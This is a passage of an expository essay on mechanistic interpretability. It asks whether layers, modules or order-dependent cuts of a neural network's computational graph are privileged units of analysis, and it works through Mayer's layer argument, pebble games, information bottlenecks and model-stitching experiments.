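# Which cuts of a neural network are privileged for analysis: layers, modules and computational order

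## Computational graphs, schedules and cuts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights, which a training procedure tunes on data. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a trained network turns its input into its output. Developers write the training procedure, but training produces the computation, so there is no design document to consult.

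To learn what a network does, one can treat it as a single object and record its inputs and outputs. Explaining how it does it requires dividing it into parts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe three steps, which are to break the network into simpler parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. A failed test may mean that the guess was wrong or that the network was divided in the wrong places. They ask how best to carve a network "at its joints" and doubt that neurons, attention heads or layers are the joints. In 2022, Matthias G. Mayer had argued for the layer on the grounds that a computation must hold the whole layer at some moment, whatever order it follows. Evaluating his argument requires some terminology.

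### The parts of a network

A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and outputs the result, called its activation. In the simplest networks, neurons are arranged in layers, and every neuron in one layer sends its activation to every neuron in the next. A layer with $d$ neurons has $d$ activations, which together are a point in a $d$-dimensional vector space called the layer activation space.

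Current language models are mostly transformers, and their parts are less uniform. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one transformer layer as two additions to it, leaving out a normalisation step:

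$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention module, $\mathrm{Attn}$, consists of several parallel attention heads. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give other positions and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It maps the vector into a wider row of neurons, applies the nonlinear function there, and maps the result back. Since every block only adds to the stream, the stream after layer $\ell$ equals the initial token vectors plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. A head in the first layer can therefore feed directly into an MLP block in the last layer. "Layer" can thus mean either a row of neurons in a simple network or an attention module plus an MLP block in a transformer.

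Researchers test claims about parts by interfering with them. In ablation, they remove a part, usually by setting its output to zero, and measure what changes. Removing almost any part does some damage, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each ablation with the removal of a random set of parts of the same number and kind. Activation patching is a gentler technique. As *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for such experiments, describes it, the researcher takes an activation from a run on one input, inserts it at the same place in a run on another, and measures how the output changes. Researchers need a list of parts before they can use either technique.

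### Graphs, schedules and states

A computational graph is a diagram of a computation in which each node is an operation and each arrow carries a value to a later operation. The weights are fixed after training, so they belong to the operations and get no nodes of their own. Here is a graph small enough to follow by hand, with an input $x$, an output $y$ and three nodes between them:

$$s = x^2, \qquad u = s + 1, \qquad t = x \cdot u, \qquad y = u + t.$$

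$x$ feeds $s$ and $t$, $s$ feeds $u$, $u$ feeds $t$ and $y$, and $t$ feeds $y$. With $x = 3$, the values are $s = 9$, $u = 10$, $t = 30$ and $y = 40$.

A schedule is an order for computing the nodes in which each node comes after the nodes it reads. Most graphs allow many schedules. For instance, the neurons within one row can be computed in any order. The five-node graph allows only one schedule, $x, s, u, t, y$, because $u$ reads $s$, $t$ reads $u$, and $y$ reads $t$.

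Now stop the run partway. Some of the values computed so far still matter, and a program could throw the others away. Mayer's computational state consists of the values that some node still to come will read. In the example it develops like this:

| Latest node computed | Computational state | Values for $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $x$ | 3 |
| $s$ | $x, s$ | 3, 9 |
| $u$ | $x, u$ | 3, 10 |
| $t$ | $u, t$ | 10, 30 |

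The value $s$ drops out as soon as $u$ exists, since $u$ was its only reader.

The same notion appears, independently of interpretability, in work on saving memory. Kusumoto, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *A Graph Theoretic Framework of Recomputation Algorithms for Memory-Efficient Backpropagation*, call a set of nodes $L$ a lower set if no arrow enters it from outside. A lower set is thus a set of nodes that a run could have computed so far. Its boundary consists of the nodes in $L$ with an arrow to a node outside $L$. Their graph leaves out the input; if the input is included, the boundary is Mayer's computational state. A schedule is a growing sequence of lower sets, and the number of lower sets measures how much freedom the graph leaves in choosing a schedule. A graph with $n$ nodes has at least $n$ lower sets and at most $2^n$.

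They used boundaries to reduce the memory needed for training. Training uses the intermediate values again when it works backwards from the error to adjust the weights, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Their method stores boundary values at chosen moments and recomputes the rest when needed, which reduced peak memory by 36 to 81 per cent on their benchmark networks.

### Complete cuts

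A complete cut is a set of nodes that every path from input to output passes through. It is minimal if removing any node would let some path avoid the set. An incomplete cut is a subset of a complete cut that some path avoids, and a single neuron in an ordinary network is usually an incomplete cut. The activations of any cut's nodes form a vector in the cut activation space. Layer activation space is the special case in which the cut is one whole layer.

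Complete cuts matter because the values on one determine the output. To see this, start at the output and write it as a function of the nodes it reads. Wherever one of those nodes lies outside the cut, replace it by its own formula in terms of the nodes that it reads, and carry on. The replacement must end, because the graph has no loops. It cannot end at an input outside the cut, because that would trace a path from input to output that misses the cut. What remains is a formula for the output in terms of the cut alone. The network $f$ therefore factors into two functions,

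$$f(x) = g(h(x)),$$

where $h$ computes the values on the cut from the input and $g$ computes the output from those values.

TruLens' *Slices*, the documentation of a software library for explaining networks, uses this factorisation to define a slice as a way of writing $f = g \circ h$, where the pre-processor $h$ computes features and the sub-model $g$ uses them. A "cut" in the library specifies where to look, either at one layer or at a list of several. A list allows cuts that span layers, but if the listed layers miss some path from input to output, there is in general no $g$ that can compute the output from their values alone.

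Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, defined a slice in the same way and used it to measure the influence of a single neuron. For one input, the influence is the rate at which $g$ changes with the neuron's value when the other values on the cut are held fixed. For many inputs, they average this rate. In the VGG16 image classifier, they cut at one convolutional layer and found that the unit with the most influence on the choice of "sports car" over "convertible" responded to the region of the car's top.

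In the five-node graph, the influence of $u$ on the output depends on the cut. On the cut $\{x, u\}$ the output is $y = u + x \cdot u$, so at $x = 3$ the influence of $u$ is $1 + x = 4$. On the cut $\{u, t\}$ the output is $y = u + t$, and the influence of $u$ on the same input is 1. The values differ because $t$ responds to a change in $u$ on the first cut but is held fixed on the second. A neuron's importance therefore depends on what else is held fixed. Leino and colleagues require influence to be the same on different slices only if the output depends on the neuron in the same way on each, which is not so here. The same difference separates activation patching, which lets everything downstream respond, from path patching, which *MURANO* describes as confining the intervention to what one chosen part transmits to another.

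### States are complete cuts, but not always the reverse

Mayer introduced the complete cut as the full computational state and gave the path condition as an equivalent test. One direction of that equivalence holds in every graph.

Once a run has its inputs, and until it produces its output, every computational state is a complete cut. During this time, every path from an input to the output begins at a computed node and ends at an uncomputed one, so it has a first uncomputed node, $w$. The node just before $w$ on the path, $v$, has already been computed, and its value is still needed to compute $w$. So $v$ belongs to the computational state, and the path passes through the state. The cut need not be minimal. For example, the state $\{x, s\}$ in the table contains $s$ although $x$ alone already blocks every path.

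The other half fails, and the five-node graph is enough to show it. Consider $\{s, t\}$. The graph has three paths from input to output:

- $x, s, u, y$
- $x, s, u, t, y$
- $x, t, y$

The node $s$ lies on the first two paths and $t$ on the third, so $\{s, t\}$ is a complete cut. It is also minimal, because removing $s$ from the set would open the first path and removing $t$ would open the third. The output is a function of these two values, $y = (s + 1) + t$, which gives $9 + 1 + 30 = 40$. But $\{s, t\}$ does not appear in the table, which lists every state of the only possible schedule. Computing $t$ requires $u$, and $s$ is no longer needed once $u$ has been computed.

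A schedule, in the sense used here, computes each node once. Under that rule, a complete cut is a set of values that would suffice to finish the run, while a computational state is a set that some run actually holds and still needs. A program that kept $s$ in memory, discarded $u$ and later computed it again could finish from $s$ and $t$ alone, but it would break the rule by computing $u$ twice. Kusumoto and colleagues exploit this kind of recomputation.

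A minimal complete cut can fail to be a state only when one of its members depends on another, as $t$ depends on $s$. (This excludes the cut that consists of the output alone, and assumes that every node lies on some path from input to output.) If no member depends on another, a schedule can reach the cut as a state by first computing its members and everything they depend on. At that point, no computed node outside the cut has a reader that has not been computed. If one did, some path from input to output would run through the node and then that reader, and the path would have to meet the cut. If it met the cut before the node, one member would depend on another. If it met the cut at the reader or later, the reader would already have been computed. Each member of the cut does have a reader that has not been computed, because minimality supplies a path that meets the cut only at that member,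 and the next node on that path cannot have been computed yet. A cut can still be a state when one member depends on another. For example, $t$ also depends on $u$, and $\{u, t\}$ is a state.

### Two things called a cut

The cuts discussed so far are sets of nodes that stand between input and output. Graph theorists call such a set a separator, and use "cut" for a division of all the nodes into two groups. Neural network researchers also often use "cut" in this second sense, when they look for groups of neurons that interact more with each other than with the rest.

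A partition of the nodes into groups also gives cuts when all the arrows between the groups run one way. Kusumoto and colleagues build their schedules from such partitions, dividing the nodes into groups $V_1, V_2, \ldots, V_k$ so that no arrow leads back to an earlier group. The first few groups together then form a lower set, whose boundary separates input from output. This is why Leino and colleagues can describe a slice as a partitioning of the network into two parts and still write it as $g \circ h$.

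A partition, though, does not in general give a separator of this kind. If $x$, $s$ and $t$ form one group of the five-node graph and $u$ and $y$ form the other, the arrow from $s$ to $u$ crosses from the first group to the second, the arrow from $u$ to $t$ crosses back, and the arrow from $t$ to $y$ crosses again. Neither group comes before the other, so the partition does not split the computation into an $h$ followed by a $g$. It might still be sensible if the nodes in each group did a job together. An argument about what a computation must hold at some moment concerns separators, so it has no bearing on whether a partition is sensible. Using "cut" only for the separator and "partition" only for the grouping avoids confusion.

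### The choice of grain

Both notions presuppose a graph, and someone has to decide what its nodes are. Mayer gives the example of addition, which one can draw as a single node or as a small network of operations on individual bits. Anyone who chooses the single node assumes that nothing of interest happens inside the sum. That assumption seems safe for addition, but less obviously so for an MLP block with thousands of neurons.

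Researchers choose the nodes of a computational graph in different ways. Much of the work concerns circuits, which are subgraphs that account for a particular behaviour of the model. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) treats each MLP as one node and splits each attention head into four (key, query, value and output). *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, lets the user score either whole heads and MLP blocks or individual MLP neurons and the separate channels of each head. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), which sorts the field by the kind of unit studied, complains that researchers often do not state their choice. Choosing nodes can also introduce unnoticed assumptions about their order. According to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), methods for finding circuits typically assume that earlier layers precede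 later ones and that attention precedes the MLP within each layer.

How much a model appears to reuse the same components, across examples or across tasks, can depend on how finely its graph is divided into nodes. Li and Subramani searched five language models for the circuits behind six tasks, once with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and once with MLP neurons. The coarse graphs had between 234 and 1,188 nodes, and the fine ones between 229,376 and 350,208. For each example of a task, they selected the top-scoring tenth of the nodes and measured what share of these were selected in at least half of the task's examples. With one of their two scoring methods, the median share was 88.6 per cent for heads and blocks and 3.9 per cent for neurons. By the same method, the coarse circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7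 percentage points more than removing another task's. The neuron circuits were much more specific.

Changing the grain also changes which cuts exist. If we merge $s$ and $u$ in the five-node graph into one node that computes $x^2 + 1$, the troublesome cut $\{s, t\}$ disappears because $s$ is no longer a node. If we make each row of neurons in a simple layered network a single vector-valued node, no run can hold only part of a layer. The claim that every run must hold all of a layer then follows from how we drew the graph. Mayer's argument establishes something about the network only if the nodes are neurons or something smaller.

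## The case for the layer

In *Trying to find the underlying structure of computational systems*, Mayer (2022) briefly argues that every run must hold a complete layer at some moment, because the next layer needs all of it. He mainly wanted researchers to look for meaningful directions in cuts that span several layers, and he offered this argument as a possible explanation in case they only ever found such directions in single layers. He does not write out a proof, but a short one shows what the argument depends on.

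### The proof

Suppose each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before it and from nothing else. Let $A$ and $B$ be consecutive layers, and suppose a run is stopped just before it computes its first neuron of $B$.

That neuron reads all of $A$, so the run has already computed all of $A$. It has computed nothing in $B$, so every value in $A$ is still needed and remains in the state. The values in layers before $A$ are no longer in the state, because only layers up to and including $A$ read them, and the run has finished those layers. The layers after $B$ cannot have begun, because they depend on $B$. The state is therefore exactly $A$. This argument does not depend on the order in which the run computes the neurons within a layer, so the result holds for every schedule.

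A companion result is that every complete cut contains a whole layer, if we count the inputs and the output as layers. If some complete cut did not, each layer would have at least one neuron outside the cut. We could then pick one such neuron from each layer. An arrow joins each of these neurons to the one in the next layer, so they would form a path from input to output that avoids the cut, which is a contradiction.

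The minimal complete cuts are therefore exactly the layers. Removing any neuron from a layer opens a path through that neuron, so each layer is minimal. Any other complete cut contains a layer plus extra neurons, so it is not minimal. Unlike the five-node graph, a fully connected network has no minimal complete cut that no run could hold as a state.

### A network with two hidden layers

Take a network with inputs $x_1, x_2$, a hidden layer $A$ of three neurons, a hidden layer $B$ of three neurons, and one output $y$. One schedule goes like this:

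| Latest node computed | Computational state | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | $x_1, x_2$ | 2 |
| $a_1$ | $x_1, x_2, a_1$ | 3 |
| $a_2$ | $x_1, x_2, a_1, a_2$ | 4 |
| $a_3$ | $a_1, a_2, a_3$ | 3 |
| $b_1$ | $a_1, a_2, a_3, b_1$ | 4 |
| $b_2$ | $a_1, a_2, a_3, b_1, b_2$ | 5 |
| $b_3$ | $b_1, b_2, b_3$ | 3 |

Between $A$ and $B$, the run holds all of $A$ and part of $B$. There are six such mixed states, three with one neuron of $B$ and three with two. Each schedule visits two of them, one of each size. A schedule can avoid any particular mixed state by computing the neurons of $B$ in a different order. For instance, a schedule that starts with $b_2$ misses the state with $A$ and $b_1$. But every schedule visits both $A$ and $B$. With layers of 1,000 neurons, there are $2^{1000} - 2$ mixed states between one layer and the next, and each schedule visits 999 of them.

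The argument's strongest point is that every run passes through the activations of $A$, whereas a mixed state occurs only in some runs. The mixed states also carry no extra information, since $b_1$ and $b_2$ are functions of $A$.

Choosing the layer determines which vector space to study, but not which directions in it are meaningful. Mayer doubts that projecting the activations onto a vector is the right way to measure a feature. In a comment on Mayer's post, Lucius Bushnaq proposes treating each activation as a function of the input and looking for a basis of mutually independent functions. He would do this in the activation space of any cut, so the proposal does not favour the layer.

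### What the proof assumes

The proof needs three assumptions: the layers are fully connected, a run computes each neuron in a single step, and no run computes anything twice. The proof depends on some of these assumptions more than others.

The result about complete cuts fails if even one connection is missing. If the arrow from $a_1$ to $b_1$ is deleted, $\{a_2, a_3, b_2, b_3\}$ is a complete cut, because every path through $a_1$ must continue to $b_2$ or $b_3$, and every other path passes through $a_2$ or $a_3$. This cut contains neither $A$ nor $B$. A run that computes $b_2$ and $b_3$ before $b_1$ holds exactly these four values just before it computes $b_1$.

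The result about states is more robust. Neuron $b_2$ still reads all of $A$, so every run holds all of $A$ at some point before it computes $b_2$, though perhaps alongside other values. A run can avoid holding all of $A$ at once only if no neuron of $B$ reads all of it. Convolutional networks, in which each neuron reads a small patch of the previous layer, lack full connection by design, and branches, skip connections and causal attention break the pattern in other ways.

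Mayer recognizes that some connections in a fully connected network might have zero weight and so transmit nothing. He suggests pruning the unimportant connections to make more cuts available. Most pruning also removes weak connections that still transmit something, so a cut that exists only because of such pruning is only approximately complete.

The assumption that neurons are indivisible matters more. Each neuron of $B$ contains a weighted sum,

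$$b_j = \varphi(w_{j1}a_1 + w_{j2}a_2 + w_{j3}a_3),$$

where $\varphi$ is the nonlinear function, and a program can build up the sum one term at a time. It starts three running sums, one for each neuron of $B$. It computes $a_1$, adds the weighted value to each of the three sums, and throws $a_1$ away. Then it does the same with $a_2$ and $a_3$. If the activations of $A$ are 2, 1 and 3, and $b_1$ gives them weights 1, −1 and 2, the running sum for $b_1$ goes from 2 to 1 to 7. The program never holds more than one neuron of $A$ at a time. It computes nothing twice, and every neuron of $B$ still depends on all of $A$.

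Part of the argument is still correct. Every run must at some point hold a full row of numbers, though they need not be activations. When a run has just computed the last neuron of $A$, no sum for $B$ can be complete, because each still lacks that neuron's contribution. If the run has discarded any other neuron of $A$, it must first have added that neuron's contribution to every sum, so it now holds a partial sum for each neuron of $B$. The run therefore holds either all of $A$ or a partial sum for each neuron of $B$.

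Computer scientists study these rules as the red-blue pebble game, in which pebbles on the nodes of a graph mark the values a machine has stored, red for fast memory and blue for slow. *Red-Blue Pebbling with Multiple Processors* (2024) gives the standard rule, under which a player may compute a node only when all its inputs carry red pebbles. It also describes a one-shot variant, in which the player computes each node only once. These two rules are the conditions of Mayer's argument. *The Impact of Partial Computations on the Red-Blue Pebble Game* (2025) relaxes the standard rule, and the running sums follow the relaxed version exactly. The player may add inputs into a node one by one, marking each arrow after using it, and may discard a value for good once all its outgoing arrows are marked.

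Which rule suits interpretability depends on the choice of grain. Mayer treats a sum as a single step because he expects no module to begin inside one and no feature to be found there. That seems right for the partial sums in the example, because adding the terms in another order would give different partial sums but the same $b_1$. But it is an assumption about which values are meaningful, and the claim that every run must hold the layer depends on it.

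The rule against recomputation does little by itself. If neurons are indivisible, a program has to hold all of $A$ whenever it computes a neuron of $B$, even if recomputation is allowed. The rule only ensures that at some moment the program holds $A$ and nothing else. But if a program can both recompute neurons and keep running sums, it no longer has to hold a whole hidden layer. It can keep the two inputs, one running sum for $y$ and one for the current neuron of $B$, and recompute $a_1, a_2, a_3$ for each neuron of $B$. It then never holds more than one neuron of either hidden layer or a full row of partial sums. This takes nine computations of neurons in $A$ instead of three, and the number rises steeply with depth, since with $L$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons each, the program computes every neuron of the first hidden layer $m^{L-1}$ times.

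### Layers as an information bottleneck

One can also argue for the layer without mentioning schedules. The mutual information $I(X;T)$ between an input $X$ and a set of activations $T$ measures how much, in bits, the activations reduce uncertainty about the input. In a simple layered network, each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it, which makes the layers a Markov chain. *Improving the Trainability of Deep Neural Networks through Layerwise Batch-Entropy Regularization* (2022) credits this view to Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) and to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017). The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that later members of a Markov chain cannot carry more information about the first member than earlier ones do. For hidden layers $M_1, \ldots, M_L$ and output $Y$,

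$$I(X;M_1) \ge I(X;M_2) \ge \cdots \ge I(X;M_L) \ge I(X;Y).$$

Suppose the two inputs in the example are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, so the input carries 2 bits. If $A$ gives the same activations for $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, it carries 1.5 bits, and no later layer can tell those two combinations apart. Half of a layer imposes no such limit, because information can travel through the other half.

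The argument depends on completeness. The output is a function of the values on any complete cut, so the input, the cut and the output always form a Markov chain. The argument picks out layers only where full connection makes them the minimal complete cuts. It can also fail to distinguish one layer from another. By the condition in *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (2018), the two sides of the inequality are equal when the later layer keeps everything the earlier one carried about the input. A noiseless layer does this if it maps different inputs to different activations, and if all the layers do so, they all carry the same information about the input. They may still differ greatly in how easy that information is to read off, which mutual information does not measure.

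A skip connection that bypasses the layer breaks the chain. If $b_1$ also reads $x_1$ directly, $B$ can respond differently to $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ even though $A$ cannot, so $B$ may carry more information about the input than $A$. *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) predicts that some of the inequalities will fail in U-Nets, which are image-processing networks whose skip connections carry data from early layers to late ones. It reports experiments that confirm the prediction. In the small example, adding $x_1$ to the cut restores the inequality. The resulting set $\{x_1, a_1, a_2, a_3\}$ is complete, but it is no longer a layer.

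### Joining two networks at a layer

If the layer is a natural place to divide a network, it should be possible to join the front of one network to the back of another there. In this procedure, called model stitching, researchers freeze both halves and train only a small map between them, the stitch, to translate the first network's activations into ones the second can use. If the two networks factor at the chosen layer as $g_1 \circ h_1$ and $g_2 \circ h_2$, the stitched network is $g_2 \circ s \circ h_1$, where $s$ is the stitch.

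Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* and called the stitched networks "Franken-CNNs". They joined the front of another network to the back of AlexNet, an image classifier whose first guess was wrong on 43 per cent of test images. Without a stitch, the error rate was above 99 per cent. A trained linear stitch after the first convolutional layer brought it back to 43 per cent, whether the front came from a second network trained on the same ImageNet photographs or from one trained to recognise places. With the stitch after the fifth convolutional layer, the error rate was 50 per cent for the ImageNet front and 65 per cent for the places front. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers hold a generic code for images and later ones something more specific to the task.

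Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights. They could stitch each pair at every layer they tried, with a rise in error of at most about 3 per cent. They could also stitch networks trained with labels to networks trained without them, with a rise of up to 5 per cent. As a control, they stitched an untrained front to a trained back, which worked badly, especially at deep layers. They took these results as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks arrive at roughly the same internal representations.

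If that were right, it would greatly strengthen the case for the layer. Mayer's argument shows only that a network must hold its layer, whereas stitching seemed to show that independently trained networks hold nearly the same thing there.

Later work has mostly undermined this reading. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined late layers of one small residual network to much earlier layers of another and still got high accuracy. This should not have worked if depth in one network corresponded to depth in the other. They suggest that the stitch produces activations that differ from those the back half normally receives but happen to give similar outputs.

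Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested how different two networks can be and still work when stitched together. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits whatever the background colour, and another to classify the same kind of image by background colour alone. They then stitched the early layers of the colour network to the later layers of the digit network, using images in which the colour always matched the digit. The stitched network was more accurate than the digit network at every layer where they tried joining the two.

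The colour front might still have passed on some information about the digit's shape, so Smith and colleagues trained a front on plain patches of colour and stitched it to a back trained on greyscale digits. They trained and tested the stitch on the patches alone, and accuracy was 100 per cent at every layer. They also replaced the front network with random vectors, clustered around one centre per class, and stitched these into an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy was under 5 per cent at the two earliest positions, 97 per cent at the third and 100 per cent at all later ones. The classifier's accuracy on its own task was 76 per cent.

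Smith and colleagues' explanation is that the front half only needs to sort its inputs into well-separated clusters, and the stitch can then send each cluster to a region that the back half assigns to the right class. Accuracy fell when they spread the noise more widely around the centres. The patch and noise experiments are not ordinary stitching, since they train and test the stitch on a task that the back half never learned, in order to rule out leaked information. But the experiment with colour and digits stays close to the usual procedure, and it is enough to show that a successful stitch does not imply a shared way of solving the task. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) gives the related reason that a stitch can succeed with a small set of activations that suffice for each behaviour and ignore the natural variation among them.

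A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, since a better one might exist. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched DINOv2, up to layer 2, to the remaining layers of SigLIP2. Both are large image models with 24 layers. When they trained the stitch directly on a classification task, accuracy was 25.1 per cent. When they first trained it to reproduce SigLIP2's final features and then trained it on the task, accuracy was 51.7 per cent. Anyone who had tried only the first method would have concluded that the models were incompatible at that depth.

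Mai and colleagues also tried training the stitch to match SigLIP2 features to DINOv2 features at the cut itself. The match there was very close, yet the final features could still be far off, especially for early cuts. The values on a complete cut determine the output, but nearly correct values need not give a nearly correct output, because later layers can amplify small errors. With the better training method, accuracy rose with depth to 71.8 per cent at layer 22, so early layers were harder to join, the reverse of the pattern in Lenc and Vedaldi. Mai and colleagues suspect that the early layers of such models reflect how each was trained. Their stitch was a small nonlinear network, which could contribute more to performance by itself than a linear map could. To check for this, they put the same stitch inside each single model, and the mixed models still did better.

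Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the front network gives almost the same activations at the cut as it does for the image. The second network, run by itself, may still respond very differently to the two inputs. They train the stitch on the synthetic inputs to reproduce the second network's own responses, then measure agreement on ordinary images. Under standard stitching, a network that had learned to rely on a telltale coloured pixel scored as very similar to a normal one at deep layers. Under the stricter test, the similarity fell to chance, but it fell much less for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and, as they admit, nobody has an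 independent measure of similarity to check the result against.

Some evidence comes from outside image classification. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) trains linear maps, with an added constant, between the residual streams of two language models. It uses these maps to transfer probes, which read a property off the activations, and steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to them. This is a stricter test of a stitch than whether it produces the correct class label, because particular directions have to keep their function in the second model. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) stitches networks that predict the consequences of actions and tests whether the stitched network can still plan. The depth of the cut could matter a great deal, and some front sections that worked in one simulated environment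 failed in the other when joined in the same direction.

Stitching therefore supports a weaker claim than it first seemed to. Networks trained on the same data often have similar representations at a layer, and the stricter test can distinguish these cases from some misleading ones. But this doesn't establish that the layer is the best place to look. Lenc and Vedaldi cut at whole layers, and Bansal and colleagues cut only between the blocks of their residual networks, where the skip connection inside each block has rejoined the main path. Neither study compared these positions with a complete cut that spans layers, so stitching may work there because the cut is complete.

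### Did hardware make the layer?

A sceptic can reply that layers exist to suit the hardware, so we should not expect them to reveal how a network works. The online discussion *Why are neural nets organised in layers, rather than as a DAG?* explains the engineering reason. A network can in principle be any directed acyclic graph (DAG), which is a graph whose arrows never form a loop, but running it one arithmetic operation at a time would be very slow. Programmers therefore group many operations into one large one, such as a matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor handles efficiently, and call the group a layer.

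This fails as an objection to the proof, because the proof depends only on the network's connections and covers every schedule, including those that no graphics processor would follow. Whatever the reason for connecting every neuron of $B$ to every neuron of $A$, training has to work within those connections, and everything the network learns to pass from $A$'s side to $B$'s has to go through $A$.

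The objection is stronger against the inference that whatever every run must hold is the natural unit of analysis. The proof does not depend on the values of the weights, so it applies equally to an untrained network. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, an untrained front had the same layers as a trained one, but at deep layers it was nearly useless to the back half. What makes a layer worth studying must therefore come partly from training.

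The boundaries between layers can also reflect an arbitrary choice. In the same discussion, a graph is layered if its nodes can be numbered so that every arrow goes from one number to the next. The five-node graph is not layered, because $x$ feeds both $s$ and the much later $t$. But an engineer could make it layered by adding nodes that copy a value forward until it is used. The layers would then hold $x$, then $x$ and $s$, then $x$ and $u$, then $u$ and $t$, and finally $y$. Up to the output, these are exactly the computational states of the original graph, in order, so the copying makes that order of computation part of the architecture.

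That graph allows only one schedule. When a graph allows many, the same construction gives a different layered network for each schedule, and all of these networks compute the same function from the same intermediate values. Each network satisfies the conditions of Mayer's proof when it is placed inside a fully connected architecture with zero weights on the unused connections, but each would lead an analyst to a different set of layers.

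## The case for cuts that depend on the order of computation

An analyst can avoid choosing between these sets of layers by dropping the requirement that all nodes of a cut have the same depth. Mayer's proposal to work in cut activation space drops this requirement, so a direction can combine activations from several depths. He hoped that some cut of this kind would correspond to the information a network uses to steer its later computations. But he did not know what makes a cut meaningful, and he expected that an algorithm for finding meaningful cuts would be very hard to build.

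The proposal changes little in a fully connected network, because its minimal complete cuts are exactly the layers. Most networks in use have some other structure, and in several of these structures layers are no longer privileged.

### Branches

Suppose an input $x$ feeds $k$ separate chains of $d$ nodes each, and the last node of each chain feeds the output $y$. Apart from the input alone and the output alone, the minimal complete cuts are the sets with exactly one node from each chain. There are $d^k$ such cuts, but only $d$ of them are level, meaning all their nodes have the same depth. With two chains of two nodes each, two of the four cuts are level, while with eight chains of four nodes each, only four of the 65,536 cuts are.

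No member of such a cut depends on another, so for each cut some schedule reaches it as a computational state. But a schedule can miss a level cut. Let the first chain be $a_1 \to b_1$ and the second $a_2 \to b_2$, so that $A = \{a_1, a_2\}$ is the first layer. A run that finishes one chain before it starts the other goes like this:

| Latest node computed | Computational state |
|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $x, a_1$ |
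| $b_1$ | $x, b_1$ |
| $a_2$ | $b_1, a_2$ |
| $b_2$ | $b_1, b_2$ |

This run is one of two, out of six possible schedules, that never hold $A$. The proof for fully connected networks fails here because $b_1$ reads only $a_1$, so a run can discard $a_1$ before computing $a_2$. Every run holds $\{b_1, b_2\}$ because $y$ reads both, so the layer argument still works where branches meet.

In *Parallel Track Transformers*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built language models with this shape. Engineers often spread a transformer over several processors, which must then exchange results twice per layer. To reduce the time spent waiting for these exchanges, Wang and colleagues split the transformer into eight narrower ones, called tracks, which exchange results only after every $D$ layers. With 48 layers and $D = 8$, the number of exchanges falls from 96 to 6. If we count a track's output after each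 layer as one node, there are $8^8$ (about 16.8 million) minimal complete cuts from one exchange to the next, and eight of them are level. The result is the same even if one track is on its second layer while another is on its seventh.

Such a network can work about as well as an ordinary one. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a 30-billion-parameter version with $D = 8$ scored 61.5 per cent, against 63.0 per cent for an ordinary transformer trained the same way. At 6 billion parameters, it scored only 36.0 per cent against the ordinary model's 56.0, although the two were close on most other tests. So a large model seems to lose little when most of its layers are no longer states that every run must hold.

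### Skip connections and the choice of nodes

With skip connections, the available cuts depend on how the analyst draws the graph. Consider one token position in a transformer, and let $o_0$ be its initial vector and $o_i$ the output of block $i$, where attention and MLP count as separate blocks. The residual stream after block $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = o_0 + o_1 + \cdots + o_\ell.$$

One option is to make each sum $h_\ell$ a node in the graph. Each block takes the latest sum as input, and its output is added to that sum to give the next one. Every path from input to output passes through every $h_\ell$, so each sum is a complete cut by itself, and every run must hold it at some point. In this graph, the layer argument holds for the residual stream.

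Alternatively, each block can read all the earlier outputs directly, without the sums. Only one schedule is then possible, and the state after block $\ell$ is $\{o_0, o_1, \ldots, o_\ell\}$, which spans every depth so far. The newest output $o_\ell$ is no longer a complete cut, because the earlier outputs bypass it.

Both graphs describe the same function, but the first keeps only the sum of the blocks' outputs, while the second keeps each output separate. If each output is a single number, the outputs 2, 3 and −1 add up to 4, and so do 1, 1 and 2, so every later block responds to both sets in the same way. The summed node is therefore better for studying what later blocks can use, and the separate nodes are better for studying which block supplied it.

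Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, compromise by using the sums as nodes but drawing separate arrows for what each sum receives through the skip connection, from the MLP and from each position that attention reads. They trace backwards from a prediction and keep only the arrows that contribute more than a set threshold. This recovers much of the information about where each sum's contents came from without putting every earlier output into the cut.

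### Networks that do not keep one sum

In an ordinary transformer the analyst is free to choose between these graphs. Some recent architectures remove that freedom. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced the fixed sum with a weighted one whose weights differ from block to block. In the notation used here, the formula in *Depth Memory* (2026) gives block $\ell$ the input

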